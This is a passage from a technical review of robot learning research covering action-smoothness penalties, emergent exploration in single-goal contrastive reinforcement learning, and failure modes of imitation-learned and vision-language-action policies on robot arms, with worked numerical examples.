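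Its weaker result on the backflip may come from the linear formula, which is a strong restriction for such a motion. The penalty is also limited because the command changes at a rate of $J\,ds/dt$, so the command can change quickly when the body moves fast, even if $J$ is small.

Task performance fell in other experiments. When Kobayashi and Yamanaka strengthened their penalty on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot rewarded for speed, the commands became smoother and the return fell, as would be expected if high speed requires abrupt commands.

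A smoothness penalty may lower the return by interfering with learning, so a lower return does not prove that the task needs abrupt commands. When Ahn and colleagues also trained Ant, using SAC, the return was 3,656 without a penalty, 2,572 with a temporal penalty at full strength from the start, and 4,251 when they increased the penalty gradually to the same final strength. The gradual increase reduced the smoothness score (lower is smoother) from 2.29 to 0.56, compared with 0.29 for the penalty at full strength throughout. The full-strength penalty therefore seems to have lowered the return more by restricting the policy early in training than by suppressing jerky commands at the end.

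### Which inputs count as nearby?

CAPS samples nearby states from a normal distribution around the current state, whether or not the robot could reach them. L2C2 instead sets the sampling range from the last movement. If a joint turned by 0.01 rad in one step, the method samples angles up to 0.01 rad on either side of the current one.

Kobayashi and Yamanaka found that this method hardly smoothed anything, and they identified three faults:

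- The method was meant to weight close samples more heavily, but it measured closeness by the input that had moved the most. With 22 inputs, that one moves by 96% of its maximum on average, so nearly every sample counts as far away. They rescaled the distance.
- The measure of difference between two policies had an upper limit, so training received almost no signal where the commands differed most. They replaced it with one that has no limit.
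- The penalty was an average over all the data, so it also kept smoothing places that were already smooth. They gave the worst cases more weight.

They tested the new version on three simulated tasks with two learning algorithms, using 20 training runs each and noisy observations. It made the commands smoother in all six combinations. Performance also improved, except for one algorithm on Hopper, a one-legged robot.

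Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, use only states that the robot actually visits, and count two states as similar if the robot could have reached either from the same previous state. An extra output of the network predicts the next command from the previous state, and a penalty pulls the actual command towards this prediction. Since the prediction is roughly an average over the states that might have followed, the penalty discourages the policy from reacting strongly to small differences between them.

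Kwak and Hwang add a temporal penalty taken from *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The penalty is based on $a_{t+1} - 2a_t + a_{t-1}$, which is zero when commands change steadily, as in 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, but not when they reverse, as in 0.01, 0.03, 0.01.

In six simulated tasks with PPO, the full method lowered the smoothness score by 43.3% on average. On Hopper the score fell by 89.5%, and the return fell from 2,902 to 2,691. When a simulated Franka arm reached for targets, the average error fell from 0.90 to 0.62 cm. In a cube-lifting task, the average return hardly changed, but returns varied about twice as much between runs. Kwak and Hwang suspect that smoothing limited exploration in some runs. They did not test the method on a real robot.

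### Are spatial penalties necessary?

Researchers have usually assumed that a temporal penalty does not protect against sensor noise, because it acts only along the path that the robot takes. Ahn and colleagues dispute this. Suppose two states, $u$ and $v$, can both lead to the same next state. The temporal penalty pulls the commands in $u$ and $v$ towards the command in that next state, and therefore towards each other. They prove that

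$$L_S \le 2L_T.$$

$L_T$ is the average squared difference between the command in a state and the command in the next state. $L_S$ is the average squared difference between the commands in two states drawn independently from those that lead to the same next state. For example, suppose $u$ and $v$ are equally likely and lead to the same next state, and the command is 0.01 in $u$, −0.01 in $v$ and 0 in the next state. Then $L_T$ is 0.0001. Half of the draws pick two different states, whose commands differ by 0.02, so $L_S$ is 0.0002, which equals the upper bound in the proof.

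The proof applies only to states that share a next state. If every next state had just one possible predecessor, $L_S$ would be zero for any policy, and the result would imply nothing about noise. Ahn and colleagues therefore also tested their method, CATS, which uses only a temporal penalty and increases it steadily during training. With clean observations, CATS lowered the smoothness score by 63.2% on average across five tasks and two algorithms. It lengthened training by 19.8%, compared with 28.6% to 83.5% for the five other methods they measured.

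A further test added noise to the observations. On Hopper with PPO, the largest noise raised the roughness score of the unpenalised policy from 1.16 to 1.94, and that of CATS from 0.22 to 0.63. With SAC, noise still made the commands from CATS much rougher, raising its score from 0.26 to 1.43, but the unpenalised policy reached 2.50. CATS was about as insensitive to noise as several methods with spatial penalties, except with SAC on a simulated lunar lander.

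Two earlier results favour spatial penalties. On the real drone, policies with only a temporal penalty scored 1.10, compared with 0.16 for CAPS. Their commands were about 20 times rougher in flight than in simulation, where they scored 0.056 and the temporal penalty had seemed sufficient. Kwak and Hwang also found that adding their spatial penalty to a temporal one made commands smoother. On Walker, a two-legged robot, the score fell from 0.54 to 0.35 and the return rose. On Hopper, the score fell from 0.24 to 0.18, but the return also fell.

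Adding a second penalty also increases total smoothing, so these results do not show that a stronger temporal penalty would have been worse. Ahn and colleagues therefore compared policies with about the same smoothness score on Hopper and Walker. Returns were similar under moderate smoothing, but under stronger smoothing the temporal penalty preserved much more return than the spatial penalty when each was used alone.

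This is good evidence that a spatial penalty is often unnecessary in simulation. The drone result could still hold, because a fast aircraft whose real dynamics differ from the simulator's may reach states that the temporal penalty never covered. Flying the drone with CATS and with CAPS, tuned to be equally smooth in simulation, would test this.

### Smoothness on real robots

Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested their redesigned penalty on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, by repeating a sequence of velocity commands ten times. Joint velocities, torques and energy use were significantly lower than without the penalty, and tracking accuracy was not significantly different. The reward already contained terms for smooth motion in both cases, so adding the penalty to the loss brought reductions that those terms alone had not. The trials seem to use one trained policy per method, so they do not show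 how much the results would vary between training runs.

Xie and colleagues ran their linear policies on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. The robot hopped while swinging its arm in a table-tennis stroke. They show the result on video but give no smoothness figures for the real robot.

Ahn and colleagues repeated their Franka experiment with CAPS and CATS. The table gives the number of successes on the real arm, including for a second task in which the arm had to put down a cube.

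| Method | Within 5 cm of target | Within 10 cm of target | Cube placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 1 of 36 | 3 of 36 | 4 of 10 |
| CAPS | 0 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 6 of 10 |
| CATS | 6 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 5 of 10 |

Both penalties kept the commands about as smooth on the real arm as in simulation, and the hand stayed near the target far more often than without a penalty. The difference between CAPS and CATS is less certain, since each row again comes from one policy per task. In simulation, CATS kept the hand within 5 cm of the target in every attempt, but on the real arm it failed for 30 of the 36 targets. Its commands were smooth, so most of the remaining error must have another cause, such as a difference between the simulated and real camera images.

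## Manipulation skills that appear before any reward

Fischer and colleagues gave their simulated arm no reward for getting closer to a target, so they started it on targets wide enough to hit by accident. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, trained a robot without this help. They gave a simulated Sawyer, a robot arm with a gripper, one observation of the finished task, such as a block lying in the left-hand bin. The robot received no reward, but it still learned to move its hand, then to push the block, and then to pick it up, all before it had ever put the block in the right place.

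The method is called single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning (SGCRL). Liu and colleagues tried it on three manipulation tasks and a maze, with five training runs each, and compared it with a policy that moves at random.

| Task | Average trials to first success | Successes of the random policy |
|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 3,197 | 0 in 600,000 trials |
| Move a block to another bin | 9,329 | 0 in 600,000 trials |
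| Insert a peg in a hole | 15,895 | 0 in 600,000 trials |
| Get through a spiral maze | 11,724 | 0 in 400,000 trials |

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach identified the skills by watching the robot at regular points in training. The order of the skills is weak evidence of an organised curriculum, because a robot cannot lift a block before it can move its hand. The detours are more interesting because the goal does not require them. The robot punched the lid until it flipped over, and the conference version of *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2025) also shows the robot knocking the block out of the bin.

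### The critic and the actor

Like soft actor-critic, SGCRL trains a critic and an actor. It repeats three steps:

1. The robot attempts the task, with the actor always aiming for the one goal $g$, and the algorithm stores the attempt.
2. The critic learns which states tend to follow which actions. One network turns a state $s$ and an action $a$ into a vector $\phi(s,a)$, and another turns a state $s_f$ that the robot reached later in the same attempt into a vector $\psi(s_f)$. Their dot product is the score of the pair. Training raises this score relative to the scores of other states $s_j$ from the stored data, by increasing

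$$\log\frac{e^{\phi(s,a)\cdot\psi(s_f)}}{\sum_j e^{\phi(s,a)\cdot\psi(s_j)}}.$$

3. The actor learns to choose actions with a high score for the state it is aiming for, plus a small bonus for varied actions.

The "single goal" applies only to the first step. In the third step, the actor trains on many goals drawn from states the robot has already visited. When Liu and colleagues trained the actor on only the one hard goal, performance fell.

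The researchers had expected SGCRL to explore badly, because the critic's scores for the goal are guesses until the robot has reached that goal, and nothing in the algorithm explicitly encourages the robot to try something new. But SGCRL did better than soft actor-critic, which rarely reached the same goal even with a reward for partial progress. It also did better than the same contrastive algorithm given a range of easy and hard goals chosen by people.

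Exploration became much less effective when Liu and colleagues replaced the critic's dot product with a single network that takes in the state, action and goal together. The robot still had the same goal, so the behaviour depends on the method's inductive bias. The experiment does not show how using two separate vectors helps.

### Why the robot moves on

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation based on the dot product $\psi(s)\cdot\psi(g)$, the critic's measure of how much a state resembles the goal. This goal similarity need not match the physical distance to the goal.

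They assume that training makes $\phi(s,a)$ equal to the average of $\psi$ over the states that follow. The actor's score for the goal is then

$$\phi(s,a)\cdot\psi(g) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\left[\psi(s_t)\cdot\psi(g)\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is slightly less than 1 and gives later states less weight. Apart from the constant in front, the right-hand side is the total reward of an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which every state pays its goal similarity. The actor therefore has an implicit reward at every step, even while the critic is wrong about where the goal is.

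The critic keeps changing this reward. At the start of training, it gives all states nearly the same vector, so they all resemble the goal. It is trained to tell visited states apart, and a component that they all share doesn't help with that. Bastankhah and colleagues fixed the length of the vectors at 1, so the shared component shrinks as the differences between states grow. Visited states stop resembling the goal, and the actor moves toward states that still do.

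Once the robot reaches the goal, the goal becomes one of the later states in the data. Training then moves the vectors for states on the successful route closer to the goal's vector, and the robot starts to repeat the route.

### Three places on a table

Suppose a hand can be on the left, on the right or at the back of a table. Each place has a two-number vector of length 1. The goal's vector is (0, 1), so a place's goal similarity is its second number. Left starts at (−0.2, 0.98), right starts at (0.2, 0.98), and back has a second number of 0.95. The hand has stayed on the left in some attempts and on the right in others, but it has never been to the back.

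Left is always followed by left in these data, and right by right, so training only has to push the two vectors apart. They differ only in their first numbers, so only those change. If $h$ is the size of the first number and the learning rate is 0.25, each update multiplies $h$ by

$$1 + \frac{1}{1+e^{2h^2}}.$$

The first update increases $h$ from 0.2 to 0.296. The vector is then slightly too long, and scaling it back to length 1 makes its first number 0.289 and its second 0.957. The goal similarity falls slightly, although the update did not use the goal.

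The actor chooses each place with probability proportional to $e^{\text{similarity}/\tau}$. The last column is for $\tau = 0.2$ and a choice between left and back.

| Updates | Similarity of left and right | Similarity of back | Chance of choosing back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 46% |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 95% |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 99% |

With a table in place of the vectors, each pair of states has its own number. The three places and the goal make 16 pairs. Training changes the entries for left and right, but not the entry for left and the goal, because the goal never occurs in the data. The similarity between left and the goal therefore stays at 0.98 however often the hand goes left.

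With vectors, all 16 similarities come from the same four pairs of numbers, so a change made to separate left from right also changes how left compares with the goal. The table of similarities has a rank of at most two, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of the same two rows. A representation is low-rank if its rank is small compared with the number of states.

### Removing the network

Bastankhah and colleagues tested the explanation on a maze of four rooms and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three positions without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They replaced the neural network with a table that held a vector of 16 numbers for each state, and started all the vectors close together. They also told the agent where each action leads.

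The agent still explored and solved the puzzle. With three disks, which allow 27 arrangements, the states it visited most came to have low similarity to the goal before it reached the goal and high similarity afterwards. The same pattern appeared with four and five disks. When the researchers replaced the vectors with a separate number for each pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as many samples to find the goal and then settled at a low success rate.

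In other experiments, the researchers manipulated the similarity directly by giving a patch of the four-room maze the same vector as the goal. An agent with an ordinary network then went to the patch far more often, and frequently detoured through it even on its way to the real goal. The researchers also moved the agent's starting point closer to the goal at several stages of training. The agent headed for the nearest region that resembled the goal, even when a shorter path led to the goal itself.

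How the agent collects its data also matters. In the table version, Bastankhah and colleagues gave the agent an imaginary goal that matched no place in the maze. When the agent always aimed for this goal, the similarity of all the rooms eventually fell to zero. When it aimed for a new random goal in each attempt, the similarity did not fall to zero everywhere, and the agent often got stuck in small areas where the similarity was slightly higher.

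### Is low rank the cause?

Bastankhah and colleagues conclude that the exploration arises from learning low-rank representations and not from approximation by neural networks. The evidence against neural networks as the cause is strong, at least for small problems, because the exploration survived when they removed the network. The role of low rank is less certain. Replacing the vectors with separate numbers stopped the exploration, but it removed both the limit on rank and the link between a state's similarity to its neighbours and its similarity to the goal, and either change could have been responsible.

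Their own proof suggests that the link matters more than the limit on rank. At the end point it describes, the vectors of all visited states are at right angles to one another and to the goal's vector. A three-disk puzzle has 26 arrangements besides the goal, so this would take at least 27 numbers per state, and a table built from vectors that long need not be low-rank. Repeating the experiment with vectors of 2, 16, 27 and 50 numbers would show whether the limit on rank contributes anything. If the agent explored equally well with 50, the shared vectors would be the cause.

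A limit on rank would still restrict what the critic can represent. *Shift Before You Learn* concludes that the successor measure, which gives how likely each state is to be visited after each other state, is not approximately low-rank unless one skips the first few steps. SGCRL's critic represents the logarithm of a related ratio, so the result applies only loosely, but it is a reason not to assume that compressing into short vectors is harmless.

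### From the table to the robot

A table with a separate entry for each state could hardly have learned the robot tasks. Dividing each of the three coordinates of the hand and of the block into 20 steps gives 64 million states, before counting the gripper. The robot first moved the block to the other bin after about 1.2 million time steps, so it could have visited at most 2% of those states by then. The network must have applied what it learned in one state to others nearby. Bastankhah and colleagues agree that this helps, and suggest that lowering the similarity of one state also lowers that of its neighbours.

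The researchers compared the network version of SGCRL with PPO plus a novelty bonus in a four-room maze. The two methods covered similar shares of the plain maze, 90% for SGCRL and 82% for the novelty method. When the researchers added a dimension that the agent could move along but that didn't help it reach the goal, SGCRL covered 40% of the enlarged space and the novelty method 65%. With a random signal in one room, SGCRL covered 36% and the novelty method 91%. SGCRL therefore wasted less effort, but this doesn't isolate the network's contribution, because the two methods differ in many other ways. The table version of SGCRL in the same mazes would be a better comparison.

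Two differences between the experiments also limit the explanation. In the table version with an imaginary goal, the agent eventually covered the whole maze and then wandered at random. When Liu and colleagues gave a network in a maze an impossible goal, the agent seemed to head towards it, got stuck, and left a fair number of states unexplored.

The other difference is that Liu and colleagues did not fix the length of the vectors in the original robot experiments. In the example with three places, the similarity between left and right falls only because of the rescaling, and would otherwise stay at 0.98. The original loss included a small penalty on large scores, which might have a similar effect, but the proof does not cover it.

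The evidence from the robot itself is observational. Bastankhah and colleagues plotted the goal similarity around the hand at several stages of the bin task. As the explanation predicts, the hand moved towards regions of high similarity, and similarity in those regions later fell. A stronger test would be to change the vectors for one region above the table, as they did in the maze, and check whether the hand goes there. The tabular experiments don't involve a hand or a block, so they explain why an agent leaves familiar states, but not why this robot learned to push before it learned to lift.

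In *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, Park, Son and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear whether this kind of exploration and larger networks are enough for longer tasks. They used the critic's vectors to calculate intermediate goals, and chose how many to use based on the task's difficulty. Their method learned to build towers of up to eight cubes without rewards or demonstrations. It performed substantially worse when they fixed the number of intermediate goals.

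### Keeping the agent out of a room

If goal similarity acts as a reward, an engineer can change where the agent explores by editing the vectors. Bastankhah and colleagues gave every state in one room of the maze the vector $-\psi(g)$, whose goal similarity is −1, the lowest possible. The agent avoided the room during training and afterwards, and found other routes to the goal. The result held for two different rooms.

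This is useful because a penalty that takes effect only after training would not prevent accidents while the robot is learning. The researchers call the experiments preliminary, and the method does not guarantee safety. A low implicit reward discourages the actor from entering a room, but an actor that still varies its actions may enter anyway. The engineer must also know in advance which states are dangerous. This is easy for a room in a maze but harder for an arm, where the same hand position can be safe with the elbow up and unsafe with it down.

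### Is the exploration emergent?

SGCRL does formally have an objective equivalent to a reward. Liu and colleagues define it as maximising the probability of being at the goal, with later times counting less. In a problem with discrete states, this is the same as giving a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. "Without rewards" means only that the robot gets no reward signal from its surroundings.

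Reaching the goal is therefore intentional, while pushing, lifting and exploring are emergent because they are not part of the objective. Some of these skills were easy to foresee, since moving a block between bins requires manipulating it. Even the method's designers did not foresee the effective exploration.

The exploration is emergent even though the actor maximises goal similarity, an implicit reward that drives it to new places. The designers did not choose which states would have high similarity or write a rule that lowers it after a visit. Both effects result from training the critic for a different purpose. For the forbidden room, however, the engineers set the similarity themselves to keep the agent out, so the avoidance is intentional even though the training algorithm is the same.

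## Controllers trained to copy demonstrations

Liu and colleagues gave their robot a goal and no examples. In imitation learning, engineers do the reverse and train a network to copy demonstrations. For $N$ recorded pairs of an observation $o_i$ and an action $a_i$, training reduces

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi(o_i),\, a_i\big),$$

where $\pi(o_i)$ is the policy's action and $\ell$ measures how far it is from the recorded one.

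The training loss has no term for collisions or for completing the task. A 5° heading error adds the same amount to the loss in the middle of an empty floor as it does beside a wall, where it causes a crash. By the strict definition, even completing the task is emergent behaviour for such a policy. The loss is also computed only on recorded situations, so if a small error takes the robot into a situation that was not recorded, training has not directly measured what the policy does there.

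### A network that copies a planner

Zhou and colleagues trained a network of this kind for the square arena with random obstacles. Its inputs are the robot's position and the distance to the nearest obstacle in 16 evenly spaced directions, which a simulated lidar sensor measures up to a range of 1. Two layers of 200 units turn these 18 numbers into a heading, and the robot moves 0.03 in that direction. The demonstrations were paths from the random-tree planner after midpoint smoothing, and every point on a path became a training example.

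The robot got stuck in about 10% of runs. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the network's local readings and lack of memory. The network is deterministic and the obstacles don't move, so a robot that returns to exactly the same position will repeat what it did there, and can loop forever.

The network also steered the robot close to obstacles. In the runs that stayed nearest to the diagonal, the robot passed so close that it seemed to drive into them. Zhou and colleagues trace this to the smoothing, which pulls the planner's paths tight around corners. Their figures for random layouts fit this explanation. The network's average clearance was 0.262, compared with 0.312 for the planner without smoothing. A straighter route through the middle of the arena could also reduce clearance, but the dynamical system stayed closer to the diagonal than the network did and still averaged 0.309.

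Training a second network on unsmoothed paths would test the explanation directly. If it is right, engineers could also fix the problem in the recordings by enlarging the obstacles during planning and smoothing.

### Half left, half right

Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead, and half of the demonstrations steer 45° to the left and half 45° to the right. If the loss is the squared error, a policy that outputs the heading $\theta$ has an average loss of

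$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-45)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta+45)^2 = \theta^2 + 2025.$$

The loss is smallest at $\theta = 0$, which sends the robot into the obstacle. A policy that always passes safely on the left has a loss of 4,050, twice the loss at $\theta = 0$. An uneven split doesn't help much. If 60% of the demonstrations go left, the heading with the lowest loss is only 9° to the left.

Zhou and colleagues avoided this by dividing the full circle into 100 headings, each 3.6° wide, and training the network to predict the probability of each. In the example, the loss becomes

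$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p_{\text{left}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\log p_{\text{right}},$$

which is smallest when each of the two demonstrated headings has a probability of one half. Straight ahead then has a probability of zero.

The controller is deterministic, so it presumably takes the most probable heading. This can turn a slight imbalance in the data into a consistent bias. If each of 100 demonstrations goes left or right at random, the split is exactly even only 8% of the time. If 52 go left and 48 go right, a network that has learned these proportions will go left every time.

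### Why mostly left?

Zhou and colleagues found that the network's straightest runs passed mostly on the left. Even these runs deviated from the diagonal by an average of 0.301, while the same search found runs with deviations of 0.162 for the planner and 0.084 for the dynamical system.

The search for such layouts is random, so the researchers restarted it many times, and the bias appeared each time. The network's architecture is symmetric, so they concluded that randomness in generating the data or in training had caused the bias.

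The restarts show that the bias comes from the network, not from an unlucky search. But every restart used the same network, and Zhou and colleagues do not report training another. Their conclusion about the cause therefore depends on the symmetry argument.

That argument is fairly strong. Reflecting the arena across the diagonal swaps left and right but leaves the start, the target and the distribution of obstacles unchanged. If the lidar directions and the 100 headings both start from due east, the reflection also maps each set onto itself. A procedure that is symmetric in every step cannot produce a bias to one side on average, so only chance could give one network a bias to the left. However, a programming detail could break the symmetry, such as a tie-breaking rule that always picks the lowest-numbered heading.

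Retraining would show whether the bias arose by chance. If ten new networks trained on new demonstrations split roughly evenly between left-biased and right-biased, chance would be the cause. If all ten favoured the left, the cause would be systematic, because chance alone would make all ten favour the same side in only one experiment in 512. Adding a mirror image of every demonstration would separate the effect of the data from that of the rest of training. If a network still favoured one side, its bias would have to come from something other than an imbalance in the data, such as its initial weights.

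### Turning noise into an action

A policy can also draw its heading at random from the predicted probabilities, which preserves the variety in the demonstrations. But if it draws a new heading at every step, the robot may alternate between left and right. One step left and one step right together move it 0.042 straight towards the obstacle. Many recent policies therefore predict a sequence of actions, called a chunk, and carry out some or all of it before predicting again.

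Diffusion and flow-matching policies generate such chunks from random noise, a little at a time. For a single heading, a flow-matching policy starts with a random number $x$ and changes it as a time variable $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The network learns the velocity

$$v(x,t) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a \mid x, t] - x}{1-t},$$

where $\mathbb{E}[a \mid x,t]$ is the average of the demonstrated actions, weighted by how likely each is to have produced the current value of $x$. The network is still trained with squared error, but the average narrows to one demonstrated action as $t$ increases.

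Suppose the two headings are again +45° and −45°, and the noise has a standard deviation of 45°. If the first draw is 22.5° and a perfectly trained network takes ten steps, $x$ first drifts towards the average, to about 16°. By the halfway point the weighted average has risen to 27°, and $x$ turns round and ends at 45°. A draw of −22.5° ends at −45°, and only a draw of exactly zero would lead straight ahead.

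In Feng and colleagues' tests on a single arm, flow matching scored higher than plain regression with all four kinds of command. This is consistent with the theory, but the scores do not show how many of regression's failures came from averaging two routes.

### Arms that never start

Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained four widely used policies to control an SO-101, an arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars. The arm had to put a green ball in a basket within 30 seconds and ignore two red balls. All four policies took in two camera images and the joint positions, and predicted chunks of joint commands:

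- ACT, a transformer network trained from scratch, predicts 100 actions at a time.
- Diffusion Policy, also trained from scratch, removes noise from a sequence of actions step by step.
- SmolVLA and π0.5 are vision-language-action models, which also take a written instruction. Both use flow matching, and their developers had already trained them on many other robot recordings. Cowling fine-tuned the part of each model that produces actions.

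The table gives success rates on ten fixed arrangements of the balls. Most rates are based on 40 attempts, and those for Diffusion Policy are based on 20 to 50.

| Policy | 12 demos | 25 demos | 50 demos | 100 demos | 200 demos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 3% | 28% | 45% | 93% | 88% |
| π0.5 | 40% | 70% | 68% | 75% | 73% |
| SmolVLA | 5% | 10% | 53% | 35% | 38% |
| Diffusion Policy, idle start removed | 0% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 40% |

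Pretraining gave π0.5 a large advantage with few demonstrations. The results for 100 and 200 demonstrations are harder to interpret, because Cowling kept the number of training steps fixed. Doubling the data halved how often a policy trained on each frame, so a flat curve could be due to too little training.

SmolVLA failed to start moving in 94 of 200 attempts. Diffusion Policy trained on the original recordings failed to start in 106 of 110. The commands stayed close to the starting pose, so the motors did not cause the failures.

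Cowling links this to the start of the recordings, where the operator typically stayed still for 2.8 seconds, or 84 frames. A policy that stays still matches this part of the recordings. On the robot, staying still leaves the next observation almost the same as the last, so the policy may stay still again.

An experiment with Diffusion Policy supports this explanation. After Cowling cut the idle frames and retrained the policy, it failed to start in only 15 of 150 attempts. An untrimmed model retrained as a control still failed in 9 of 10 attempts, so a change in the equipment probably did not cause the improvement. But the idle frames do not always have this effect. Two other untrimmed models, trained with a running average of the weights, failed to start in only 8 of 20 attempts.

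The evidence for SmolVLA is weaker, because Cowling has not yet retrained it on the trimmed recordings. Chunk length may explain why some policies froze and others did not. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA predict about 1.6 seconds ahead, so the recorded chunks for many of the opening frames contain no movement. ACT predicts 3.3 seconds ahead, so its chunks usually include the start of the movement, and the policy started moving in all 300 attempts. But π0.5 predicts no further ahead than SmolVLA, was trained on the same untrimmed recordings, and never froze either.

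### The same recordings, different seeds

Cowling trained four SmolVLA models with different seeds for each number of demonstrations. They all started from the same pretrained weights, so the seed changed only the order of the data and the random noise used in training. These are the results for 200 demonstrations, with ten attempts per model:

| Seed | Never started | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 |
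| 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 |

The four models differed in how often the arm started moving, and chance in the attempts alone would rarely produce differences that large (p = 0.001). Once the arm had started, the models succeeded at statistically similar rates. Training noise therefore seems to have had more effect on whether the arm moved than on how well it handled the ball. No seed was reliably best across all five amounts of data, which suggests that no seed is good for SmolVLA in general.

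A model's score also varies between tests, so comparisons of single models need caution. When Cowling tested the same model twice on the same ten arrangements, the number of successes differed by two on average. Two models tested ten times each have to differ by about six successes before chance is an unlikely explanation. For ACT and π0.5, any differences between seeds were too small to detect with confidence.

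The choice of which weights to train had a much larger effect on π0.5. It succeeded in 130 of 200 attempts when Cowling trained the whole action-producing part, but in 4 of 110 with a method that adjusts only 0.07% of the weights. The recordings, the pretrained model and the number of steps were the same. In a small pilot, a tenfold higher learning rate raised the score of the 0.07% method from 0 to 5 out of 10, so that method probably needed different settings.

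The number of demonstrations also affected smoothness, which the loss does not measure directly. The commanded joint angles jump where one chunk ends and the next begins. For ACT, the typical jump fell from 4.6° with 12 demonstrations to 2.3° with 200, and for Diffusion Policy it fell from 8.1° to 1.0°. SmolVLA and π0.5, the latter with its whole action-producing part trained, had jumps of 1.4° to 2.1° regardless of the number of demonstrations. When Cowling adjusted only 0.07% of π0.5's weights, the jumps were 4.0° to 5.0°, so pretraining alone does not make the commands smooth.

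### Recovering from a failed grasp

In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) measured how often policies recover from a failure without help. They fine-tuned three vision-language-action models and trained ACT on 100 demonstrations for each of four tasks, then ran every policy 20 times per task. The tasks were moving a pen, sorting blocks by colour, packing snacks into a box and putting a pen in a holder.

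| Policy | Average success | Recoveries, all tasks | Recoveries, packing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 33.75% | 2 of 31 (6.45%) | 0 of 17 |
| SmolVLA | 32.5% | 1 of 31 (3.23%) | 0 of 16 |
| Wall-X | 51.25% | 8 of 39 (20.51%) | 5 of 17 |
| π0.5 | 56.25% | 8 of 26 (30.77%) | 6 of 12 |

The counts are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 1–16% for SmolVLA and 17–50% for π0.5. The difference between these two is probably real, but the difference between Wall-X and π0.5 could easily be due to chance. It is also unclear what counts as an opportunity to recover. Yu and Qiu define it as any failure event, yet π0.5 had unstable grasps in 18 sorting attempts and only 8 recorded opportunities.

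Cowling's data can also be used to compare how often each policy recovered after the gripper first closed without the ball. π0.5 went on to succeed in 9 of 41 such attempts (22%), ACT in 23 of 135 (17%), SmolVLA in 6 of 38 (16%) and Diffusion Policy in 8 of 67 (12%). Many of ACT's misses came from models trained on only 12 demonstrations, which almost never succeeded. Excluding those models, ACT recovered at least 27% of the time. A policy with no robot pretraining can therefore recover from a missed grasp, at least on an easy task.

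Recovery is emergent in both studies, since the loss has no term for it, but this doesn't explain where it comes from. The pretraining data for π0.5 may include operators who missed a grasp and tried again, and the model could be copying them. The model might also retry without having seen such examples. After a miss, the ball is still on the table and the gripper is near it, much as they were just before the first attempt, so a policy that responds to the scene would grasp again.

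To decide between these explanations, one would have to remove the recoveries from the pretraining data and pretrain the model again. A second model, pretrained after removing the same amount of other data, would serve as a control. If both models recovered equally often, recorded recoveries would not be necessary. The test should cause the same failures for every model, for example by taking the ball out of the gripper at a fixed point, because a better model would otherwise face fewer and perhaps different failures.

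Neither study includes such an experiment. SmolVLA was pretrained and still scored low, so pretraining alone is not enough. An easier first step would be to look for retries in the 400 demonstrations that Yu and Qiu published. If there are none, ACT cannot have copied its two recoveries from them.

### Reading progress from the arm's own pose

If every demonstration succeeds, the arm's pose and the state of the task always change together. The gripper never reaches the basket empty, so the rules "open the gripper when it is above the basket" and "open the gripper when it is above the basket and holding the ball" both fit the recordings perfectly and have the same loss. A policy that follows the pose alone will continue to the basket after a missed grasp and deliver nothing.

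Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, argue that this shortcut is a root cause of policies' failure to retry. Yu and Qiu observed policies continuing as if an earlier step had succeeded, which is the behaviour the shortcut would produce. They recorded this error in 52 of ACT's 53 failed attempts and 16 of π0.5's 35. Misreading the camera images could also cause the error, so these counts do not identify the cause.

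Zhao and colleagues tried to break the link between pose and progress by changing the training data. Between two steps of a task, they moved the arm to a random pose and then back to where the next step begins. They trained π0.5 on the return movement and the next step, but not on the random movement, so that the model would learn to continue from many poses.

On four simulated tasks, this raised the average success rate from 60.5% to 70%. Adding separately trained skills for repairing the scene, such as standing up a fallen object, raised it to 73.5%. On a real arm, the full method stacked blocks in 30 of 40 attempts, compared with 25 for ordinary π0.5, and inserted a block in 22 of 40, compared with 18. The differences on the real arm could be due to chance. The simulated gain supports the explanation only indirectly, because more varied recordings could help a policy for other reasons.

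Another approach removes the joint readings from the policy's inputs. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) reports that policies with these readings rely on them too heavily and overfit to the recorded trajectories. Without them, average success on real robots rose from 0% to 85% in tests at new heights and from 6% to 64% at new horizontal positions. The design also uses relative hand commands and two wide-angle wrist cameras, which supply the information the policy needs in place of joint readings.

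The same shortcut might explain why some robot arms never start moving. In *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, an engineering student describes a policy that matched held-out recordings well but mostly jittered in place. According to the student, the policy had learned to continue whatever motion the joints were already making, so it had no way to start from rest. Hiding the joint positions in up to 60% of training examples reportedly solved the problem, but the student reports no comparison with and without this change.

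Cowling's trimming experiment cannot show whether Diffusion Policy responded to the resting arm's joint positions or to the camera's view of the arm, because trimming changes the actions paired with both. Training the policy on the untrimmed recordings without joint positions would separate the two. To test for the more general shortcut, one could move the arm to its usual pose above the basket while the ball is still on the table. The policy is following the pose if it opens the gripper there, and using the scene if it goes back for the ball.

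## The same training run twice, with different behaviour

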